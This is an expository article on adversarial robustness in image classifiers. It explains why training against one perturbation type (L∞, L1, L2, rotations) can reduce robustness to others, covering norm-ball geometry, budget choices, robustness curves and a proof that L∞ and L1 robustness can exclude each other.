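# Why robustness to one perturbation type can trade off against another

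## Perturbation types, robust accuracy and what counts as a tradeoff

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In image classification, the standard case, a neural network that labels almost every picture in a test set correctly may mislabel nearly all of them once an attacker adds carefully chosen faint noise. The main defence is to train the network on altered pictures, but this protects mostly against the kind of alteration used in training. A network trained to resist faint noise on every pixel often remains vulnerable to large changes to a few pixels or to a slight rotation, and is sometimes more vulnerable to them than an undefended network. Researchers disagree about whether this conflict comes from the data, the training methods or the size of the changes they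 allow.

Much of the evidence comes from two small datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1.

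### Perturbation sets and budgets

A claim about robustness must specify what the attacker may do. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues start with a set S of allowed changes, the perturbation set, and ask for a classifier that no change in S can fool. For added noise, S normally contains every change of size at most ε, where the size depends on the norm used to measure it.

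A perturbation of an image with three values could be r = (0.3, −0.4, 0). Its L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 0.4. Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7.

The norms hardly differ on an input of three values, but they allow different attacks on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are ε∞ = 8/255 (about 0.03), ε2 = 0.5 and ε1 = 12. An L∞ attacker may shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives an L1 norm of about 96, eight times the L1 budget. An L1 attacker may change twelve values from 0 to 1, more than thirty times the change the L∞ budget allows for any one value. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, note that researchers choose budgets so that no set of allowed perturbations contains another. If one did, a model robust to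 the larger set would also be robust to the smaller one, and there would be no tradeoff between them.

Some small changes to a picture are large in every norm. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves edges across pixels and so changes many values a lot, although a person sees the same scene. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, study an attacker who rotates the image by an angle φ and then shifts it by (a, b) pixels, which moves the pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, to

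(u cos φ − v sin φ + a, u sin φ + v cos φ + b).

The budget here allows rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so it can try a grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, 775 combinations in total, and keep any that causes an error.

### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

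No such grid is feasible for noise on thousands of values, so both attack and defence rely on optimisation. Mądry and colleagues write the defence as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E [ max over r in S of ℓ(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and E for the average over the data. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging allowed change to each image, and the trainer then solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low despite these changes. Training on attacked images in this way is called adversarial training.

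The usual method for the inner problem is projected gradient descent, which despite its name climbs the loss:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction and strength of each value's effect on the loss.
3. Take a step of fixed length α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. If the step has left S, go back to the nearest point of S.
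5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

The norm affects steps 3 and 4, as Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Suppose the gradient is (2, −0.5, 0.1). The steepest L∞ step of length α is (α, −α, α), which moves every value by the full amount because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change. The L2 step follows the gradient, giving roughly (0.97α, −0.24α, 0.05α). The L1 step changes only the most sensitive value, giving (α, 0, 0). Changing one value at a time is very slow on a real image, so practical L1 attacks change a batch of the most sensitive values together. For L∞, step 4 clips each value of the perturbation to the range from −ε∞ to ε∞.

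Training then updates the network's weights to lower the loss at the perturbed image. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses when the attack has found the true maximum. Projected gradient descent only approximates that maximum, so adversarial training is a heuristic that works well.

How well adversarial training works depends on the dataset and the network. On MNIST with ε∞ = 0.3, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. A one-step attack cut the accuracy of the same architecture, trained normally, to 6.4%. Much smaller networks learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave the same answer for every image.

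### Robust accuracy, for one type and for several

The robust accuracy of a classifier f against a perturbation set S is the share of inputs that it labels correctly under every change in S:

A(f; S) = P[ f(x + r) = y for all r in S ]

With several sets S₁, …, Sₙ there are two natural ways to combine the scores. Union accuracy lets the attacker pick the worst perturbation type for each image, and average robust accuracy takes the mean of the separate scores:

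A_union(f) = A(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

A_avg(f) = [ A(f; S₁) + … + A(f; Sₙ) ] / n

Union accuracy can never exceed average accuracy. An image counts towards the union only if the classifier withstands every perturbation type on it, so it also counts towards each separate score. The union is therefore no higher than the lowest separate score, as *S2O* (2026) states explicitly, and the lowest score is no higher than the mean. The gap between union and average can be wide. If a model withstands L∞ noise on six images out of ten and L1 noise on six out of ten, its average is 60%, but its union accuracy can range from 20%, if the two sets of images overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if they are the same.

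Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider the average the clearer measure of a tradeoff and the union the right one for security, since a real attacker will use whatever works. Papers use the term "union" inconsistently. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, use "Union accuracy" as defined here, while *Generalist++* (2025) reports the mean of the L∞ and L2 scores under the heading "Union".

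Published values of robust accuracy are nearly always upper bounds, because an attack can miss harmful changes that a better attack would find. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, scored 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. Gradient-based attacks can also fail on some networks that are not robust to the perturbations, a problem known as gradient masking. Certified robustness rests on a mathematical guarantee, so it gives a lower bound instead.

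### Three claims that share the word "tradeoff"

The most modest claim, which is well established, is that a model trained against a single perturbation type (a specialist) does badly against others. *TaFD* (2026) still gives this as the reason for building joint defences. The top three rows of the table below show it on CIFAR-10, using Croce and Hein's figures for an 18-layer network at the usual budgets. The L∞ specialist has 48.1% accuracy against L∞ noise and 6.3% against L1 noise.

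| Model (robust accuracy, %) | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ specialist | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 38.0 | 6.3 |
| L2 specialist | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 40.5 | 20.9 |
| L1 specialist | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 48.8 | 22.1 |
| No-tradeoff reference | 48.1 | 68.7 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 48.1 |
| Joint model, worst of three attacks | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 53.4 | 44.0 |

By itself, this shows a lack of transfer rather than a conflict, since the L∞ specialist wasn't trained to resist L1 noise. It is stronger evidence of conflict when a defence reduces robustness to another attack. On MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues found that L∞ training cut accuracy under the rotation-translation attack from 26.02% to 1.20%, although on CIFAR-10 it rose slightly, from 2.80% to 6.02%. The harm can also go in only one direction. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial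 Training via Bandit Optimization*, briefly trained an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time and measured the effect on its robustness to the others. Training on norm-bounded noise helped against most "semantic" attacks, such as artificial fog or snow, but training on most semantic attacks hurt robustness to norm-bounded noise.

A stronger claim concerns joint models, single networks trained against several types at once: that they do worse on each type than the specialists do. Testing it requires a figure for what a joint model would score if robustness to one type cost nothing in robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh supply one. Let A₁*, …, Aₙ* be the accuracies of the best specialists, each against its own type. A joint model that gave nothing up would match all of them, so the reference values are

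average: (A₁* + … + Aₙ*) / n

union: the lowest of A₁*, …, Aₙ*

In their own CIFAR-10 experiment, with smaller budgets of ε∞ = 4/255 and ε1 = 2000/255 (about 7.8), the specialists scored 71.0% and 66.2%. The references are therefore 68.6% for the average and 66.2% for the union. The fourth row of the table applies the same rule to Croce and Hein's specialists. Their joint model, trained on whichever of the three attacks did the most damage to each image, falls short of the references by 5.4 points on the average and 4.1 on the union. Most of the loss is in L1 robustness.

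The reference for union accuracy is less trustworthy than the one for average accuracy because it assumes that the classifier's failures overlap as much as possible, so that every image it gets right under the hardest perturbation type it also gets right under the others. A model that matched both of Tramèr and Boneh's specialists exactly, but failed on different images under each attack, could have a union accuracy as low as 37.2%. A shortfall in union accuracy may therefore come from failures on different images rather than lost robustness to any one type, so a shortfall in average accuracy is clearer evidence of a tradeoff.

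Both references also depend on good specialists. The L1 specialist that Maini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 kept only 7.9% accuracy against L1 attacks at ε1 = 12, while Croce and Hein's reached 59.5% at the same budget. Using the weaker specialist would set the union reference at 7.9%, and the joint model of Maini and colleagues, at 47.0%, would seem to have avoided the tradeoff only because the specialist was poor.

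The strongest claim is that no classifier, whatever its size or training, can resist both types. Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when this holds in a precise sense. For two equally common classes, it means that no classifier has an average robust accuracy above 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves 50%, since no perturbation can change its answer. They prove that L∞ and L1 noise are mutually exclusive on one artificial data distribution. Wang and colleagues use "mutually exclusive" more loosely, for pairs where training against one type reduces robustness to the other under fixed training conditions.

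If a joint model falls short of its reference, that doesn't show the tradeoff is unavoidable, because a better network may exist that nobody has trained. Even if the tradeoff is inherent and no classifier can match both specialists, some classifier may still have robust accuracy far above chance on both perturbation types.

### Three views of the cause

One view is that the conflict comes from the data, because one perturbation type destroys the features that survive another, so no classifier can be fully robust to both. Tramèr and Boneh offer this as a hypothesis for real images. They suspect that networks rely on superficial statistics that resemble the artificial distribution in their paper, though they acknowledge that this distribution is much simpler than real data.

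Others regard the tradeoff as an artifact of training and capacity. Maini and colleagues argue that earlier joint training settled on poor compromises. They raised union accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 40.6% to 47.0% by changing the attack used in training. Zhang and Wang point to competition between norms within a single set of weights. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) concludes that larger networks help but that the gains so far are limited.

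Another view is that the tradeoff depends on the perturbation budgets. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) identify L∞ and L1 as the main conflicting pair on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets. They find that the main conflict is between L1 and L2 when ε∞ is reduced to 2/255, and between L2 and L∞ when ε2 is increased to 1.5. Tramèr and Boneh likewise describe settings of their artificial problem in which a classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 noise.

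Each of these views may be right about part of the tradeoff, but they have different implications. If weak attacks and poor optimisation produce the tradeoff, it may disappear when researchers prove robustness rather than infer it from failed attacks. If the data produce it, no classifier for real images can match the specialists on every perturbation type at the budgets in use, however large the network or good the training.

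## How norm balls overlap and how budgets are matched across perturbation types

A norm and a budget ε define a norm ball, the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. For an input of two values, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. At similar sizes these shapes overlap almost entirely, but two-dimensional shapes are a poor guide to the overlap for images, which have hundreds or thousands of values. Robustness to the perturbations in one ball guarantees robustness to those in another only where the balls overlap, and the overlap depends on the chosen budgets.

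### When neither ball contains the other

The L1 ball reaches furthest along the axes. Its extreme points are spikes, perturbations that spend the whole budget on a single value, and a spike has an L∞ norm of ε1. If ε1 is no larger than ε∞, even the spikes fit inside the L∞ ball, and so does the rest of the L1 ball. The extreme points of the L∞ ball are its corners, which change all d values by ε∞ and so have an L1 norm of d·ε∞. If ε1 is at least that large, the L1 ball contains the whole L∞ ball. Neither contains the other when

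ε∞ < ε1 < d·ε∞

On CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε∞ rounded to 0.03, the L1 budget must lie between 0.03 and about 92, and the usual value of 12 does. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, give the condition for any two norms Lp and Lq with p < q:

εq < εp < d^(1/p − 1/q) · εq

The usual L2 budget of 0.5 also keeps the balls from nesting. An L2 budget must be between 0.03 and 1.66 to avoid nesting with the L∞ ball, and between 0.22 and 12 to avoid nesting with the L1 ball.

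When one norm ball contains the other, there is no conflict in union accuracy to study, because union accuracy equals robust accuracy against the larger ball. The best specialist for that ball is therefore also the best joint model.

### What L1 and L∞ robustness imply for L2

A classifier that resists both L1 and L∞ noise on an image must also resist some amount of L2 noise. That amount depends on the shape of its decision boundary, the surface in input space where its answer changes.

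If the boundary can have any shape, the only perturbations sure to be harmless are those in the union of the two balls. To leave the union, a perturbation needs at least one value above ε∞ and an L1 norm above ε1. The way to do this with the smallest L2 norm is to change one value by ε∞ and spread the rest of the L1 norm evenly over the other d − 1 values. The same holds for any p above 1, so Croce and Hein obtain the smallest Lp norm outside the union as

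[ ε∞^p + (ε1 − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1) ]^(1/p)

At the CIFAR-10 budgets, the smallest L2 norm of a perturbation that reaches the edge of both the L1 and L∞ balls is √(0.03² + 11.97²/3,071), or about 0.22. This perturbation changes one value by 0.03 and each of the others by about 0.004, which is one brightness step in an 8-bit image. An L2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 can go well beyond both balls.

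The guarantee is much stronger for an affine classifier, which multiplies the input values by fixed weights, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. Its boundary is flat, so the inputs that receive one label fill a half-space. A half-space that contains two points also contains the straight line between them. If it contains both balls, it therefore contains their convex hull, which consists of every point on a line from one ball to the other. Croce and Hein prove that the smallest Lp norm outside the hull is

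ε1 / (ε1/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q)

where α is the fractional part of ε1/ε∞, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L2, p and q are both 2, and the formula reduces to √(ε1·ε∞) when ε1/ε∞ is a whole number. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is 400, so the radius is √(12 × 0.03) = 0.60.

The square root comes from a short calculation. Let w be the classifier's weights and m the distance between the image's total and the threshold. L∞ noise can move the total by up to ε∞‖w‖₁, and L1 noise by up to ε1‖w‖∞. If the classifier resists both, m is at least as large as each of these, so ‖w‖₁·‖w‖∞ is at most m²/(ε1·ε∞). Since ‖w‖₂² is never more than that product, ‖w‖₂ is at most m/√(ε1·ε∞). L2 noise of size ε2 can move the total by up to ε2‖w‖₂, so it can reach the threshold only if ε2 is at least √(ε1·ε∞).

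The usual L2 budget of 0.5 thus fits inside the hull but not inside the union. An affine classifier that resisted L1 and L∞ noise on CIFAR-10 would also resist L2 noise, but a classifier with a curved boundary might fail at less than half the L2 budget. On MNIST, with the usual budgets of ε∞ = 0.3 and ε1 = 10, the L2 radius is about 0.46 for the union and 1.74 for the hull. Both are below the usual L2 budget of 2.0, so even an affine classifier would need additional robustness to L2 noise.

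The hull radius doesn't depend on the number of input values, but the union radius shrinks as that number grows because an attacker can spread the same L1 norm over more values. Croce and Hein calculate that the hull radius can be up to 3.8 times the union radius for MNIST images and 5.3 times for CIFAR-10 images.

Many neural networks are affine only in pieces. In a ReLU network, whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, the input space divides into flat-sided regions, and the network is affine inside each one. If a single region contains both balls around an image, the hull gives the right guarantee there. Croce and Hein based a method of training with certificates on this fact. Their later paper, *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, uses the same geometry to justify training against only L1 and L∞ attacks. Their L1 specialist fits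 this reasoning, since it was trained without L2 attacks but was nearly as robust to L2 noise as the L2 specialist. Real networks can evidently have more L2 robustness than the union guarantees.

### Balls of equal volume

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020) uses volume to argue that a defence against L∞ noise should do little against L2 noise, and vice versa. It proves that when an L2 ball and an L∞ ball have equal volume, the share of each inside the other tends to zero as the number of input values grows.

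The proof depends on how random noise behaves in high dimensions. Set ε∞ to 1 and pick a point at random in the L∞ ball, so that each of its d values falls anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The square of such a value is 1/3 on average, so the point's squared L2 norm is close to d/3 when d is large. The L2 ball of equal volume has a squared radius of only about 2d/(πe), or 0.234d. Nearly every point of the L∞ ball is therefore too long to fit inside it. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the overlapping share by roughly

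exp[ −(1/3 − 2/(πe))² · d ]

For CIFAR-10, this comes to about 10⁻¹³. The paper lists 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which doesn't follow from its formula. At realistic budgets, an L∞ ball with ε∞ = 0.03 has the same volume as an L2 ball with ε2 = 0.8, but a random point in the L∞ ball has an L2 norm of about 0.96.

This result holds for random noise, but attacks don't choose perturbations at random. Croce and Hein used small budgets in their 2019 CIFAR-10 experiments, ε1 = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, for which most of the L1 ball's volume lies inside the L∞ ball. The volume argument implies that L∞ robustness should protect against nearly all L1 noise at these budgets. Yet when they attacked an undefended network, none of the L1 adversarial examples lay inside the L∞ ball, and none of the L∞ examples lay inside the L1 ball. A random L1 perturbation spreads its budget over all 3,072 input values, whereas an L1 attack concentrates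 it on the few that affect the network most.

The volume the balls share also depends on the budgets. At the usual ε1 = 12 and ε∞ = 0.03, a random point in the L1 ball has on average 1.4 coordinates larger than 0.03 in absolute value, and only about a quarter of the L1 ball lies inside the L∞ ball.

Araujo and colleagues found that L2 and L∞ attacks produce perturbations in different regions. They used projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of about 0.03 and an L2 budget of about 0.8. L2 perturbations of an undefended network had an average L∞ norm of 0.075, more than twice the L∞ budget. After L∞ training, this rose to 0.20 while the L2 norm stayed at 0.83, so the attack had shifted to larger changes in fewer values. L∞ perturbations of an L2-trained network had an average L2 norm of 1.64, close to the norm of 1.7 at a corner of the L∞ ball.

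Part of this separation comes from the attack, because projected gradient descent tends to use its whole budget and so ends up at the edge of the ball. Attacks that search for the smallest harmful perturbation behave differently. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) ran such an L2 attack in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* and found that 70% of its adversarial examples against an undefended network lay inside both balls. After L∞ training, 29% lay inside both and 71% lay inside only the L2 ball. The balls overlap close to the original image, where an undefended network makes many of its errors, and L∞ training removes many of those errors.

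This may help explain why robustness transfers between L2 and L∞ more than the volumes suggest. In the same experiments, L∞ training raised accuracy under the L2 version of projected gradient descent from 0% to 37%, compared with 52% for L2 training. An L∞ guarantee covers almost none of the L2 ball's volume, but this doesn't mean the two kinds of robustness conflict, since a classifier can be robust to perturbations from two sets that don't overlap at all.

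### Ways of matching budgets

To compare perturbation types fairly, researchers need budgets that are equally strong in some sense. They have tried several methods, which give different answers.

Most perturbation budgets follow convention. The standard budgets for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, are ε∞ = 4/255, ε2 = 3.0 and ε1 = 40. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use these values as reference points in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Using conventional budgets makes papers comparable, but it is little evidence that the budgets are comparable across norms. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no stated reasons for the conventional values. They examined 22 papers from three recent machine learning conferences and found that 12 reported results at only one budget.

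One way to match budgets is to give the norm balls equal volume. On CIFAR-10 this pairs ε∞ = 0.03 with ε2 = 0.8, as Araujo and colleagues did, and the same calculation gives an ε1 of about 34, nearly three times the usual 12. The conventional L1 attacker is much too weak by this standard, but the standard is doubtful because volume predicts little about where attacks succeed. In 2019, Croce and Hein instead used the convex hull of the L1 and L∞ balls. They took ε∞ and ε2 from earlier work and set ε1 so that √(ε1·ε∞) was slightly above ε2, which gave ε∞ = 2/255, ε2 = 0.1 and ε1 = 2 on CIFAR-10.

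Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, matched attacks by the damage they do. They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against perturbations in the three norms, changes to an image's JPEG encoding, and elastic deformations, which shift pixels by small, smoothly varying displacements. For each type they chose a range of budgets. At the smallest budget, adversarial training should leave ordinary accuracy about the same as with no defence. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce accuracy in adversarial training or distort images enough to confuse people. When they deliberately mismatched the ranges, L1 and elastic attacks appeared stronger than they did in the full results.

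If budgets are matched by how much they reduce accuracy, the match depends on the network tested. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's network trained against L∞ perturbations does so much worse against L1 perturbations than against L∞ ones that the usual L1 budget would seem far too large. With their network trained against L1 perturbations, the same budget would seem too small. No pair of budgets can be balanced for both networks unless their robustness to the two norms happens to fall in the same way as the budgets grow.

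The norms were meant to approximate human judgement, since an adversarial perturbation should not change what a person sees. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, point out that no norm can match human judgement exactly. Whether a person notices a change depends on the image and on where in the image the change falls, but a norm assigns a given perturbation the same size regardless of either. Human judgement can still set an upper limit on the budget, because a classifier should not be robust to changes large enough to alter an image's true label.

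### Robustness curves

Much of the difficulty comes from summarising robustness in each norm with one number. A robustness curve instead plots robust accuracy against the budget. Each correctly classified image counts as a success until the budget reaches the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the curve never rises as the budget grows. Göpfert and colleagues propose replacing scores at a single budget with these curves, although they plot error rather than accuracy.

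For an affine classifier, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve of robustness against perturbation budget. The Lp distance from an image to the decision boundary is m/‖w‖q, where m is the absolute value of the classifier's output, w is its weight vector, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Switching from L∞ to L1 therefore multiplies every image's distance by the same factor. Such a classifier can seem strong against L∞ noise and weak against L1 noise at one pair of budgets, and the reverse at another, only because the budgets fall at different points on the same curve.

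A curved decision boundary can also change the shape of the accuracy-versus-budget curve. Göpfert and colleagues give an example where the boundary is a parabola and every data point is at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Accuracy against L2 noise drops from 100% to zero at a budget of 1. Accuracy against L1 and L∞ noise falls gradually, because the points' L1 and L∞ distances from the parabola vary. No conversion between budgets could make the three accuracy curves match.

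Curves for different classifiers can also cross, so which classifier looks more robust can depend on the budget. Risse and colleagues prove that the curves can cross any finite number of times. Given any two finite, non-overlapping lists of budgets, they construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The data points lie on a line, each classifier is a single threshold, and the points are spaced so that the two classifiers lose accuracy alternately as the budget grows.

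Which of two real networks is more robust can also depend on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network kept 62% accuracy at ε∞ = 1/255, while one trained with certificates kept 57%. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network kept 8% and the certificate-trained one 27%. The ranking can also change with the norm. Risse and colleagues compared a network trained for L2 robustness with one that Croce and Hein had trained for all norms at once. The L2-trained network was more robust against L∞ noise at 2/255 but less robust against L2 noise at 0.1, the budget it was trained for.

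The choice of budgets can therefore make it look as if there is a tradeoff. Scionis and colleagues measured curves of accuracy against budget for 30 published defences, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, by searching for the smallest perturbation that causes each image to be misclassified. The CIFAR-10 networks included the joint model of Maini and colleagues, trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, and a recent L∞ specialist. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the joint model had 58.9% accuracy and the L∞ specialist 70.3%, so joint training seems to have reduced L2 robustness by more than 11 points. At larger L2 budgets, the joint model is more accurate. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of joint training because the networks also differ in other ways, but it shows how much a conclusion can depend on the budget chosen.

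The choice of budget can also hide a tradeoff. Near a budget of zero, a model's robust accuracy is almost the same as its ordinary accuracy, and at a very large budget almost every model fails, so a tradeoff can only appear at intermediate budgets. Kang and colleagues found that training against elastic deformations with a budget of 4 or more generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against all the other perturbation types. They would have missed this tradeoff with a single budget, and because it held across a range of matched budgets, they could attribute it to the perturbation types rather than to an unlucky choice of ε.

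Full robustness curves also show that specialisation is not just an artifact of the conventional budgets. Scionis and colleagues score each defence by dividing the area under its curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical best defence, which withstands as large a perturbation on each image as the most robust network in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the best defence against L∞ noise scored 87.7% for L∞ but 25.5% for L1, while an L1-trained network scored 81.9% for L1 but 43.3% for L∞. The joint model of Maini and colleagues came third for L1 and fifteenth for L∞. On ImageNet, three networks ranked near the top for every norm tested, but all ten defences had trained only against L∞ noise, so the result cannot show how those three compare with L1 specialists.

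Averaging over a curve still leaves some choice of budgets. The area weights all values of ε in the range equally, including budgets well beyond the usual ones, and two defences can have equal areas even if one is stronger at small budgets and the other at large ones. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for a given use.

### Tradeoffs between budgets of one norm

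Two balls of the same norm are always nested, so they cannot produce a conflict in union accuracy. They can still produce one in average accuracy, because the classifier that is most accurate against large perturbations may not be the most accurate against small ones.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* measures this on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, L∞ noise and twenty steps of projected gradient descent. A budget of 0 means unperturbed images. The reference row applies Tramèr and Boneh's no-tradeoff rule by using, for each budget, the model trained at that budget.

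| Training (robust accuracy, %) | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 32.4 |
| Trained at 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 65.6 |
| Trained at 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 | 69.3 |
| Trained at 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 | 70.6 |
| Trained at 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 | 69.8 |
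| No-tradeoff reference | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 74.0 |
| Conditional network, set to 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 73.1 |
| Conditional network, set to test budget | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 | 74.7 |

The network trained at 8/255 has the best union accuracy of the five specialists, as nesting implies, but it loses 11.0 points on unperturbed images, 6.5 at 1/255 and 3.5 at 2/255. Its average is 4.2 points below the reference, a shortfall similar to the 5.4 points that Croce and Hein's joint model lost across three different norms. A modest drop in average accuracy therefore does not by itself show that two norms conflict.

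The last two rows suggest that much of this cost is avoidable. The conditional network trains on all five budgets and takes the budget as an extra input, which it uses to rescale its internal features. When this input is fixed at 8/255, the network behaves as a single ordinary classifier, yet it does better than the 8/255 specialist at every budget and comes within a point of the average reference. The remaining shortfall is on unperturbed images and at 1/255. When the input is set to the attacker's actual budget each time, the network exceeds the average reference, but it is then a family of classifiers with shared weights, and using it requires knowing how strong the attack is. The method works less well on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, a larger conditional network set to the test budget had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for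 the specialist.

A conflict between two budgets of one norm can also be unavoidable. Suppose a dataset has only two images, which belong to different classes and are a distance of 3 apart. A boundary halfway between them protects both images at a budget of 1.4. At a budget of 2 the two balls overlap, so a classifier can protect at most one image. To do so, it must give that image's label to everything within a distance of 2, which includes some points within 1.4 of the other image. Maximizing accuracy at the larger budget therefore halves the accuracy at the smaller one. CIFAR-10 images are much too far apart for this to explain the losses in the table. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images from different classes, among 10,000 in CIFAR-10, have an L∞ distance of 0.27, more than eight times the largest budget tested.

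## A data distribution on which L∞ and L1 robustness exclude each other

In the two-image example, the conflict arose because no classifier could protect both images against the larger budget. Two norms can also conflict when each budget is easy to resist on its own. Tramèr and Boneh describe a data distribution on which one simple classifier resists L∞ noise, another resists L1 noise, and no classifier does better than chance against both. Their proof is the strongest evidence that a tradeoff can come from the data.

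### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced the distribution to study a different tradeoff, between L∞ robustness and accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 coordinates:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d = independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1

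η = α/√d

The strong coordinate, x₀, gives the right label with probability p₀, which Tsipras and colleagues set to 0.95 in their example. Each of the d weak coordinates is only slightly correlated with the label. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, the mean η is 0.02, so the noise in a weak coordinate is fifty times as large as the signal, and its sign matches the label 50.8% of the time.

Together, the weak coordinates are more informative than the strong one. When a classifier adds them up, the signal grows in proportion to d for a fixed η, but the noise grows only in proportion to √d. The sum has a mean of dη = 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of √d = 100. Its sign is right unless the noise pushes it more than two standard deviations the wrong way, so the classifier is correct 97.7% of the time. Because η shrinks as 1/√d, this accuracy depends on α but not on d.

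An L∞ attacker can change every coordinate slightly, which is enough to reverse the faint signal in the weak coordinates but hardly affects x₀. An L1 attacker can reverse x₀ by concentrating the whole budget on it, but that budget is far too small to reverse thousands of weak coordinates.

### The theorem and its proof

Tramèr and Boneh set the budgets at ε∞ = 2η and ε1 = 2. They prove that every classifier then has an average error of at least 1/2 against the two perturbation types. In terms of robust accuracy, every classifier f satisfies

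A(f; S∞) + A(f; S₁) ≤ 1

where S∞ and S₁ are the two perturbation sets.

The proof uses only one attack of each type. The L∞ attack subtracts 2yη from every weak coordinate and leaves x₀ unchanged. This shifts the mean of each weak coordinate from yη to −yη, as if the input belonged to the other class. The L1 attack replaces x₀ with −x₀ and leaves the weak coordinates unchanged. Since x₀ is always 1 or −1, this perturbation has L1 norm exactly 2, and x₀ now behaves as it would in the other class. Within each class the strong coordinate is independent of the weak ones, so when an attack reverses one group, the other gives no evidence of the attack.

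After either attack, the two groups of coordinates come from different classes:

| True label | After the L∞ attack | After the L1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | strong as in class +1, weak as in class −1 | strong as in class −1, weak as in class +1 |
| −1 | strong as in class −1, weak as in class +1 | strong as in class +1, weak as in class −1 |

Inputs with label +1 after the L∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs with label −1 after the L1 attack. The same is true with the labels swapped. Let a be the probability that f answers +1 when the strong coordinate is as in class +1 and the weak ones are as in class −1. Let b be the probability that f answers +1 in the opposite case. The accuracy of f is then

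under the L∞ attack: ½a + ½(1 − b)

under the L1 attack: ½b + ½(1 − a)

These add up to exactly 1 for any a and b, because the same inputs have opposite labels under the two attacks, so every answer that is correct under one is wrong under the other. Robust accuracy is measured against the most damaging perturbation in each set, which does at least as much harm as these attacks, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 1. Their average is at most 50%, and therefore so is union accuracy.

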